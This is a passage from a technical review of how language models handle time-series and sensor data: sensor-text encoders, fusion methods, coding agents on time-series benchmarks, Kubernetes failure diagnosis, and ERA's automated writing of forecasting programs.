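| Random forest on standard statistics | None | 65.2% | 79.0% |
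| SLIP with randomly paired captions | Sensor data and wrong captions | 55.4% | 59.6% |

PatchTST, which has 0.9 million weights and uses no text, did best on both. All its layers were trained on the task, while the others were frozen, so the result does not show that SLIP's pretraining was useless. But a hospital that only needs these labels would have no reason to add a language model.

Pairing captions at random lowered SLIP's average over all 11 datasets to 62.2%, so the content of the captions matters. An untrained encoder would also have been a useful control, since Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim found that untrained encoders can score within a few points of pretrained ones.

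The comparison with the retrained SensorLM comes closest to testing language pretraining, because SensorLM learned its text representations from captions alone. It averaged 73.6%, 3.6 points below SLIP, but SLIP with a fixed patch size scored 74.2%. The adjustable patches therefore seem to account for most of the gap, and the pretrained language model and all other differences between the two designs together for about 0.6 points.

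For zero-shot labelling, language pretraining may matter more. SLIP averaged 39.4% across the 11 datasets (34.8% with fixed patches), compared with 30.6% for the retrained SensorLM. On ECGs, SLIP's accuracy was only 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five categories. Its F1 score of 5.4% is about what a model would get by putting every ECG in the same category.

### Soft prompts and cross-attention

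Fusion gives the encoder's output to a language model that can already hold a conversation. With soft prompts, a small trained network converts each patch vector to the length of the language model's word vectors. The converted vectors go into the prompt between the words, and the language model processes everything as one sequence. ChatTS and one version of OpenTSLM work this way. The drawback is a longer prompt, since a full twelve-lead ECG split into patches of 32 readings would add 1,884 vectors.

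Cross-attention keeps the signal outside the prompt. First, a network called a resampler condenses the patch vectors into a fixed number of vectors $Z$, however long the recording is. New layers inside the language model then let each word vector $x$ draw on them:

$$x' = x+\gamma\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(ZW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)ZW_V.$$

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are trainable, and $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared. The trainable number $\gamma$ sets how strongly the signal affects the text. If $\gamma$ is 0, the language model behaves exactly as before.

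In both versions of OpenTSLM, the prompt includes the original mean, standard deviation and sampling rate as text, because rescaling removes them from the signal.

### OpenTSLM

Langer and colleagues built OpenTSLM from Llama and Gemma models with 270 million to 3 billion weights. They tested it on accelerometer readings from eight activities, on EEGs from five sleep stages, and on 3,138 different questions about ECGs. The table gives the best F1 score for each type of input.

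| Input | Activity | Sleep stage | ECG questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, after fine-tuning | 60.4 | 9.1 | out of memory |
| Plot, after fine-tuning | 44.0 | 18.6 | 26.2 |
| Soft prompts | 65.4 | 69.9 | 33.7 |
| Cross-attention, new encoder | 65.4 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| Cross-attention, frozen Chronos-2 encoder | 67.6 | 68.3 | 41.9 |

The encoder performs clearly better than digits or plots on sleep and ECG data, at least for language models this small. On activity data, where each recording lasts only 2.56 seconds, digits perform fairly close to the encoder.

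The study's main comparison doesn't include a specialist network without a language model, but SLIP's experiments used sleep recordings from the same source. In those experiments, a linear classifier on a frozen Chronos-2 encoder had an F1 of 73.8. OpenTSLM reached 68.3 with the same encoder and a language model on top. The gap is approximate because the two studies may have used different channels and divided the recordings differently. Still, there is no evidence here that the language model improves recognition of the signal.

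The language model in OpenTSLM adds an explanation, which it writes before giving its answer. Five cardiologists reviewed 84 of these explanations for ECGs and judged 92.9% of the interpretations correct or partly correct. Their ratings were positive for 65.5% of the explanations on identifying ECG features, 62.5% on reasoning, and 85.1% on taking account of context such as the patient's age. On the full test set, the same model got 46% of its answers right, so an explanation that a cardiologist finds partly correct may still lead to a wrong answer.

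The training data are one possible reason. GPT-4o wrote each example explanation from a plot and the correct answer, although it did badly at working out the answers from such plots alone. OpenTSLM may therefore have learned to write plausible justifications that do not depend on the signal. Changing the signal and checking whether the explanation changes would test this.

### ChatTS and TSAlign

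In *ChatTS*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) generated time series from chosen attributes, so each series came with a detailed description and they did not need recordings with written descriptions. They fine-tuned the ChatTS model only on this artificial data, including generated questions and answers, then tested it on real data with six tasks on matching series to language and four on reasoning.

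Later studies used ChatTS as a baseline. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a version with 8 billion weights scored 96.3% on TSQA, whose questions mostly concern general patterns in artificial series, but only 41.2% on recognising activities and 55.2% on recognising sleep stages. SLIP, whose language model is about a thirtieth of the size, scored 99.8%, 64.4% and 74.2% on the same tasks. Learning to describe artificial trends and spikes seems to prepare a model poorly for recognising sleep stages.

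TSAlign, published in June 2026, comes from the group that tested GPT-2 on 62 forecasting datasets. Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Recognition to Understanding* that forecasting makes little use of language models' strengths. Their benchmark, TSCognition, has 41,086 multiple-choice questions that combine several channels with written background. Questions at the highest of its five levels require a decision, such as whether to add computing capacity when a server's load rises.

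TSAlign first finds the main directions in which the language model's word vectors vary. It compares each patch vector $h$ with these directions, mixes them into a vector $z$ according to the similarity, and adds the result to the patch:

$$h'=h+g\,z,\qquad 0<g<1.$$

TSAlign computes the gate $g$ from the patch. It keeps both the patch and the mixture of word vectors, whereas Time-LLM replaces the patch with the mixture. A second set of gates in TSAlign then combines the channels into one sequence, and training updates the encoder and the whole language model.

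The version of TSAlign built on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 87% across the five kinds of question. The same language model, fine-tuned on the same questions with the series written as digits, averaged 46%. GPT-5.1, also given digits but not trained on the benchmark, averaged 70%. TSAlign used about 17 times fewer tokens than writing the series as digits and three times fewer than plotting it.

The main results do not include a run without the series, so they do not show directly how many answers a model can guess from the wording. But accuracy fell to 49% when Qiu and colleagues reduced each channel to a single vector, so a model can probably guess no more than about half of the answers from the wording alone.

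Across six classification datasets, TSAlign's weighted average was 64.6%, compared with 53.3% for the best of the networks without language models, which included PatchTST and TimesNet. About three-quarters of that difference comes from a single-lead ECG dataset with four classes, where TSAlign scored 42.9%, TimesNet 26.2% and PatchTST 24.8%. Guessing would give 25%. PatchTST classified 76% of the PTB-XL ECG recordings correctly in the SLIP study, so the networks without language models were probably badly trained here, and the result is weak evidence that a language model helps to read ECGs.

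The main ablations changed the patches, the alignment and how channels were combined, but all kept the pretrained language model, so they cannot show whether its pretraining contributed to the scores.

### Changing the language model

None of the studies described here tested a fused system with a randomly initialized language model. Two replaced one pretrained language model with another, which at least shows whether a larger one helps.

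A larger language model improved OpenTSLM's answers to questions about ECGs but not its identification of sleep stages. With the frozen Chronos-2 encoder, OpenTSLM identified 80.7% of sleep stages with the smallest language model (270 million weights) and 78.3% with the largest (3 billion), while accuracy on ECG questions rose from 38.4% to 44.3%. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced SLIP's language model with the larger Llama 3.2 1B. Accuracy on ECG questions rose from 37.2% to 43.5%, while the sleep score and the linear classification of ECGs hardly changed.

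A likely explanation is that the sleep task always uses the same question, while the ECG test has thousands of different ones. A larger language model may interpret the questions better without extracting more information from the signal.

Pretraining the encoder on captions was not essential for answering questions either. OpenTSLM with Chronos-2, an encoder that had never trained on text, scored higher than SLIP on sleep questions (80.7% against 74.2%) and slightly higher on ECG questions (38.4% against 37.2%). Both used Gemma 3 270M as the language model. The SLIP paper compared SLIP only with the version of OpenTSLM that used a weaker encoder, trained from scratch.

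*Gravity-Aware Hierarchical Routing for Lightweight SensorLLM on Human Activity Recognition* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a smaller language model did hurt performance. SensorLLM, an earlier activity-recognition system, pairs a Chronos encoder with a language model. When the compact TinyLlama replaced the original language model, the system still recognised walking and running fairly well but often confused standing, sitting and lying.

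Gravity pulls along different axes of an accelerometer depending on posture, so the mean of each channel helps to distinguish the still postures. Li and colleagues gave the means and standard deviations directly to the classifier, which improved recognition of these postures without a better language model. They tested this on only one dataset.

### The shortage of paired signal and text

People caption photographs on the internet, but they rarely write descriptions of accelerometer data. Cai and colleagues note that raw sensor data are hard for people to interpret, which makes annotation slow and expensive. Most of the 30 datasets in their survey have only category labels or no annotation. Seven have something closer to text, such as clinical reports, medical records or captions. Before SensorLM, the studies of wearable sensors and text that Zhang and colleagues list had at most 214 participants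 and about 5,000 hours of data.

Software can write captions for any amount of sensor data, but a caption calculated from the readings adds no information to them. A model that learns to reproduce such captions perfectly has learned to do what a short script already does. In SensorLM's retrieval test, the model was given one day of data and picked the right caption from 40,000 in 96% of cases. But these captions came from the same templates as the training captions and state to the minute when events happened, so the model could find the right one by matching times and trends, without having learned anything about health.

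The captions also determine what the encoder can ignore. Identifying sleep stages depends partly on brief bursts in the EEG called spindles, and diagnosing heart conditions depends on the exact shape of each beat. SLIP did slightly worse on these two tasks than models trained without captions, and Chen and colleagues suggest this is because its captions leave out such details.

More captioned sensor data seems to help mainly with matching signals to words. Cutting SLIP's pretraining data to less than a fifth lowered zero-shot accuracy from 39.4% to 21.6%, but lowered accuracy with a trained classifier only from 77.1% to 74.3%.

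Clinical reports are a better source because doctors write down conclusions that no template calculates. But doctors often draw on the patient's history and other tests, so a report may describe things that aren't visible in the signal, and a model trained on it could learn to state them anyway.

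## Language models that analyse measurements by writing code

A language model can analyse a recording without taking the readings as input. It writes a program that loads the data, runs the program, reads the output, and then either writes another program or answers. A language model in a loop like this is usually called an agent. The readings stay in a file, so a long recording uses no more tokens than a short one.

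### Finding a damaged bearing

Suppose an engineer has ten seconds of data from a vibration sensor on a motor, at 12,000 readings a second, and asks whether a bearing is damaged. As digits, the 120,000 readings would take about 480,000 tokens. An agent would probably start with a few lines of code that compute the discrete Fourier transform,

$$X_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N},\qquad f_k=\frac{k\,f_s}{N},$$

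where $x_n$ are the $N$ readings and $f_s$ is the sampling rate. The size of $X_k$ shows how strongly the frequency $f_k$ is present. Here the frequencies are 0.1 Hz apart and go up to 6,000 Hz.

The program prints only the largest peaks, which takes a few dozen tokens. Suppose there is one at 30 Hz and a cluster around 3,000 Hz. The motor turns 30 times a second, so the first peak is just the rotation of the shaft. The bearing has nine balls, and each ball's diameter is 0.2 times that of the circle on which the balls sit. If the outer ring has a damaged spot, the balls hit it at a frequency of about

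$$\frac{9}{2}\times 30\times(1-0.2)=108\ \text{Hz}.$$

The bearing may still be damaged even if there is no clear peak at 108 Hz. Each impact is very short and makes the metal ring at a much higher frequency, so the damage may appear as ringing near 3,000 Hz that swells and fades 108 times a second. The agent therefore writes a second program that keeps only the frequencies near 3,000 Hz, computes the envelope (how the strength of the ringing changes over time), and takes the envelope's Fourier transform. Peaks at 108 and 216 Hz would suggest damage to the outer ring.

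| Step | Language knowledge | Ordinary signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Load the file | Working out what the columns and units mean | Reading the numbers |
| Look for strong frequencies | Choosing a Fourier transform | Computing it |
| Predict the fault frequency | Recalling the formula | Arithmetic |
| Revise the analysis | Knowing that impacts make metal ring | Filter, envelope, second transform |
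| Answer | Linking 108 Hz to the outer ring | None |

Textbooks cover everything in the middle column, and standard software does everything in the last column. No step needs a network that can process raw vibration data.

An agent can still make a mistake without getting an error message. If the file doesn't give the sampling rate and the agent assumes 10,000 readings a second, the 108 Hz peak appears at 90 Hz. That is three times the shaft speed of 30 Hz, so the agent could dismiss the peak as a normal effect of rotation. The shaft's peak would also move, from 30 to 25 Hz, which a careful analyst would notice.

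### Digits, code or both

Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, gave language models the same questions in three set-ups. In the first, the models received the series as digits and had no tools. In the second, they could examine the series only by writing Python code, with no limit on the number of runs, and they received the output and any error messages. In the third, they had both the digits and the code tool.

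The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks. TimeSeriesExam has 746 questions about patterns, noise, similarity, anomalies and causality. TSFU has 2,000 questions about features such as trends, outliers and volatility.

| Model and benchmark | Digits | Code | Digits and code | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, TimeSeriesExam | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% | 40.1% |
| qwen3-next-80b, TimeSeriesExam | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% | 40.1% |
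| gpt-oss-120b, TSFU | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 29.3% |

Code alone helped gpt-oss-120b but made qwen3-next-80b worse, which the researchers attributed to its weaker programming. Both models did best with digits and code together. Compared with code alone, adding the digits raised scores by 8 to 12 percentage points on TimeSeriesExam but by less than 3 on TSFU.

Some of the benefit of code may come from using fewer tokens rather than from better analysis. On TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b used 3.3 times as many tokens per question with digits as with code, and 26.8% of its digits-only answers hit the 30,000-token limit, compared with 4.2% of its code-only answers. A higher limit might not have helped much, because the model did no better with 40,000 tokens in trial runs.

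Code helped most where the answer depends on a calculation. On questions about whether one series influences another, gpt-oss-120b scored 45.8% when reading the digits and 65.3% when writing code. On whether a series' statistical properties stay constant over time, its score rose from 28.0% with digits to 46.0% with code. Reading the digits worked better for outliers (74.0% against 65.0%) and sudden breaks (52.0% against 44.0%). A program finds an outlier only if its threshold is right, even when the outlier stands out in the list of numbers.

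These are open models from 2025, and newer ones write much better code. Even so, writing code may not be the best way to answer this kind of question. The small model that Zisling and colleagues fine-tuned to read plots scored 89.9% on what appear to be the same 746 questions, although its training tasks were similar to those questions.

### Sound methods, misread results

To find out why the agents failed, Rechtorík and colleagues had a language model check every answer against a list of possible problems. An answer could have several problems.

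| Problem | Digits | Code | Digits and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable overall strategy | 33% | 10% | 9% |
| Suitable strategy, wrong specific method | 7% | 24% | 19% |
| Misinterpreted result | 40% | 33% | 32% |
| Too little evidence for the answer | 47% | 30% | 25% |
| Programming mistake that affected the result | – | 4% | 3% |

When the agents used code, they usually chose a sensible type of analysis, and programming mistakes rarely affected the result. But they misinterpreted the results in about a third of their answers. They often set arbitrary thresholds or treated one convenient measurement as if it described the whole series.

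In one example, an agent had to say how the period of a square wave changed. It looked for the points where the signal changed sign, found none after the 510th of 1,024 readings, and wrongly concluded that the wave had stopped, when its pattern had changed. The same program would also fail on a wave that switches between −1 and 1 and later between 1 and 3, because the later part never crosses zero. The researchers suggest that showing agents a plot might prevent some of these mistakes.

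Another agent never got its code to run, so it decided to "assume that the correlation is positive" and answered on that basis. When agents with access only to code based their answers on something other than its output, they were right 42% of the time, compared with 64% overall.

The percentages in the table are rough. The answers were checked by gpt-oss-120b, which had also written most of them. Its judgements matched 90.3% of human labels on 36 examples, but the researchers had chosen it from five candidates using those same examples, and the two people who labelled them agreed only moderately.

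### Calling forecasting models as tools

An agent's code can also call a trained model to process the readings, leaving the language model to handle the context. For example, a grid operator's agent might send the load history to a time-series foundation model, receive forecast quantiles, and adjust them for a factory closure it has read about.

*LLM Agents for Time-Series* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 47 systems in which a language model makes at least one decision that changes a multi-step analysis. Five of the 14 systems for forecasting and reasoning use statistical or machine-learning models as tools, as do seven of the eight for finding and diagnosing anomalies. According to the survey, agents have become competitive on forecasting leaderboards by using strong time-series models rather than replacing them.

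The systems divide the work between language models and other software in different ways. CastFlow has planning, action, forecasting and reflection stages, and a dedicated forecaster makes the numerical prediction. ARGOS keeps a company's existing anomaly detector and uses a language model to write fixed rules that correct the detector's typical errors. In Grid-Agent, a language model proposes ways to relieve an overloaded electricity network, and conventional power-flow software calculates whether they would work.

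The evidence that the language model improves the results is weaker. Xu and colleagues argue that such a system must beat its own forecasting model running alone, and they find little evidence that language components achieve this. They also note that one can't tell from the final error whether the reasoning, the handover or the forecast was at fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they base their design advice on recurring patterns in published systems, not on controlled experiments. A useful control would be a short script that always calls the same forecaster. The agent should clearly beat the script when relevant news is available, and at least match it when there is none.

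### Diagnosing failures in computer systems

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests agents on 59 failures in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many computers. For each failure, the agent gets a snapshot of alerts, events, logs, metrics and request traces, along with a map of how the services connect. It searches these files with shell commands for up to 100 turns, then names the components that caused the failure.

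An agent that misses any true cause scores zero. If it finds them all, its score is

$$\frac{\text{true causes named}}{\text{all components named}}.$$

Naming the one true cause and one innocent component therefore scores 50%.

When Artificial Analysis launched its *ITBench-AA Benchmark* in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol was first with 56.2%, and Step 5 Preview had 55.6%. The top score rose by about nine points in six months, but the best agents are still far from reliable.

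Longer investigations didn't produce better diagnoses. GPT-5.5 took 31 turns on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%. According to Artificial Analysis and IBM, models that investigated too much tended to list extra causes, which were either symptoms or the software that the testers had used to inject the fault. Naming the injection software is not entirely wrong, so models lost some of those points because of how the benchmark defines a cause.

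The benchmark is also only a partial test of measurement analysis, because much of the evidence is text. In the published example, users could not reach a website. The agent used alerts, traces and logs to narrow the problem to the front end, then found a configuration file that blocked the front end's network traffic. It could have done that without interpreting any time series. Rerunning the benchmark without the metrics would show how much the numerical data contribute.

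### Writing new analysis software

Some systems go further and have a language model write the forecasting method itself. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a Google system now called ERA, for Empirical Research Assistance. People supply a problem, data and a numerical score to improve. A language model writes a program, the system runs and scores it, and the model then rewrites one of the programs so far. ERA picks the program $u$ with the highest value of

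$$\text{rank}(u)+\frac{c}{|T|}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)},$$

where rank is higher for programs with better scores, $|T|$ is the number of programs, $V(u)$ counts visits to $u$ and its descendants, $N$ is the sum of these counts, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours programs that ERA has rarely tried to improve, so the search can return to an earlier idea when the current one stops working.

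On the forecasting benchmark GIFT-Eval, ERA first wrote a separate program for each of 92 datasets. Together, these programs beat every entry on the leaderboard of 18 May 2025, even with the five largest datasets scored as if ERA had only matched the naive forecast. ERA then wrote one program for all 97 datasets using only basic Python libraries. The program subtracts a base level, a trend, seasonal patterns and holiday effects in turn, then corrects for recent errors. Its MASE was 0.734, or about 27% less error than the seasonal naive forecast. People gave ERA some help, including advice to use a holiday calendar in a run that lowered the error from 0.82 to 0.77.

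The best current time-series foundation models have about 10% less error than this program, although the comparison is approximate because GIFT-Eval has since corrected its scoring. That is still a remarkable result for a program that contains no neural network and was written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model by today's standards. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol barely beat the seasonal naive forecast when it had to continue the digits itself. Those test problems were different and probably harder, but the gap suggests that a language model can write a program that forecasts better than the model does directly.

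Better language models also write better forecasters. On a flu-forecasting task with the same search of 128 programs, the error was 93.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 84.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 74.6 with GPT-5 and 72.7 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Aygün and colleagues measured these errors on the validation data that the search used to compare programs, so some of the improvement could be overfitting.

Searching this way can generally lead to overfitting. Xu and colleagues raise this concern about SEA-TS, another system that evolves forecasting programs. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally good, and each validation score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1%. The program with the best score would then seem about 3.2% better than it is.

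The surest check is to forecast events that haven't happened yet. In its first COVID test, which was retrospective, ERA had an average error of 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But ERA used hospital data as they stood in May 2025, after any corrections. Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, report that its later forecasts of flu, COVID and RSV admissions ranked at or near the top of the CDC's public leaderboards.

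### Data from scientific instruments

A project that estimates carbon dioxide from the weather satellite GOES-East is a closer test of transfer to sensor data than hospital admissions, which are counts. NASA's OCO-2 satellite measures the gas precisely, but it covers a strip only about 10 kilometres wide and returns to each place every 16 days. GOES-East scans much of the western hemisphere every ten minutes, but its 16 broad wavelength bands were not designed to measure carbon dioxide.

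In *Quantification of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Geostationary Operational Environmental Satellite*, Sonabend-W, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on about three million places and times observed by both GOES-East and either OCO-2 or its successor, OCO-3. One part of the network predicts the usual carbon dioxide level from the location and date. The second part estimates the deviation from that level, using ten successive GOES-East scans and weather and surface data. The second part doesn't receive the location, so it can't memorise a map, and the researchers added noise to its weather data to make it rely more on the satellite readings. The network reproduced realistic variations in a year of data kept out of training, though it will never be as precise as a dedicated instrument.

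Dorfman and Brenner describe this network as developed with ERA. They don't say which design choices came from the software and which from the scientists, so it is hard to judge how much the language model contributed.

The review *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports that agents given only earlier papers and open data from detectors at CERN reproduced measurements of the Higgs boson and other phenomena. Reproducing a published result is easier than finding a new one, because the agents may know roughly what the answer should be. A stricter test would change a value in simulated data without telling the agents and check whether they found it.

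### Does the language model need to perceive the signal?

The bearing example and ERA's forecasting program suggest that it often doesn't. This is good evidence against the claim that language models are useless for industrial signals, but not against LeCun's view of what text teaches them, since he accepts that they can program. The carbon dioxide project even supports part of his argument, because the network that reads the satellite's 16 bands learned to do so from the satellite's own data, not from text. The project also shows that a language model can help to build such a network.

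That approach requires a way to score each program. ERA could test thousands of forecasting programs because their forecasts could be checked against past data. For a rare machine fault, there may be only a few confirmed cases to check against, and for a new kind of fault there may be none. Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving a predictive model from scientific discovery, which also requires reasoning about causes.

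Without a suitable score, an agent depends on methods that people have already described. In the health benchmark by Li, Xiao and colleagues, models that could write Python still did badly on signals for which they knew no rule. Giving models the readings as digits, in addition to code, improved results on TimeSeriesExam, so some direct access to the readings is useful even in a form as clumsy as text.

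A factory that always asks the same question about the same bearings can use a fixed script, which needs no language model once it is written. Agents are more useful when the questions or the equipment keep changing. Neither Rechtorík and colleagues nor Artificial Analysis and IBM report a comparison with such a script, so their results don't show how large agents' advantage over one is.

### Patterns nobody thought to compute

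An agent that works only through code can't notice anything its programs don't measure. Suppose a ten-minute ECG should contain 720 beats but is missing one. The average heart rate changes by about 0.14%, and the main frequency hardly changes at all. A program that lists the gaps between beats would reveal the missing beat, but the agent has to think of writing it. Someone looking at the whole trace might notice the gap without planning to look for it.

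An agent can write the code to train a neural network, which can learn patterns that nobody has named. The difficulty is then getting enough training data. The carbon dioxide network had three million examples, while a hospital may have only a handful of recordings of a rare disorder.

### Live data

Agents are too slow to examine fast signals as they arrive. GPT-6 Astra used the fewest turns on ITBench-AA, with an average of 12.9. If each turn lasted five seconds, a vibration sensor taking 12,000 readings a second would produce about 770,000 more readings before the agent answered.

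The usual solution is to have the agent write the monitoring program in advance. The program then runs at full speed without the language model, as ARGOS's rules do. But machines wear and operators change their settings, so a program that worked at first may raise false alarms months later. Repeated automatic retraining on recent data can also lead the program to treat a developing fault as normal.

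CALM, one of the systems in the survey by Chen and colleagues, is meant to prevent this by using a language model to decide whether a change is a brief disturbance or a lasting shift. Only lasting shifts go into the training data. But a slowly failing bearing also causes a lasting shift, so the decision may require maintenance records or an inspection as well as the signal.

### Checking the analysis

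A program that runs without errors can still answer the wrong question. *StarCodex* (2026), which applies coding agents to measurements of Starlink's satellite internet service, identifies a gap between writing code and producing validated analysis that others can reuse. Code is still much easier to check and correct than an answer that comes straight from a network's weights. An engineer can read the bearing program, see that it assumed 10,000 readings a second, correct the number and run it again.

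Engineers can also test the program on recordings with known faults, or add an artificial 108 Hz fault to a healthy recording and check that the program finds it. These tests check the calculation but not the agent's interpretation of the output, which was the more common source of error in TimeSeriesExam and TSFU. To test the interpretation too, engineers need to have the agent write its diagnosis before it learns which recordings contain the fault.
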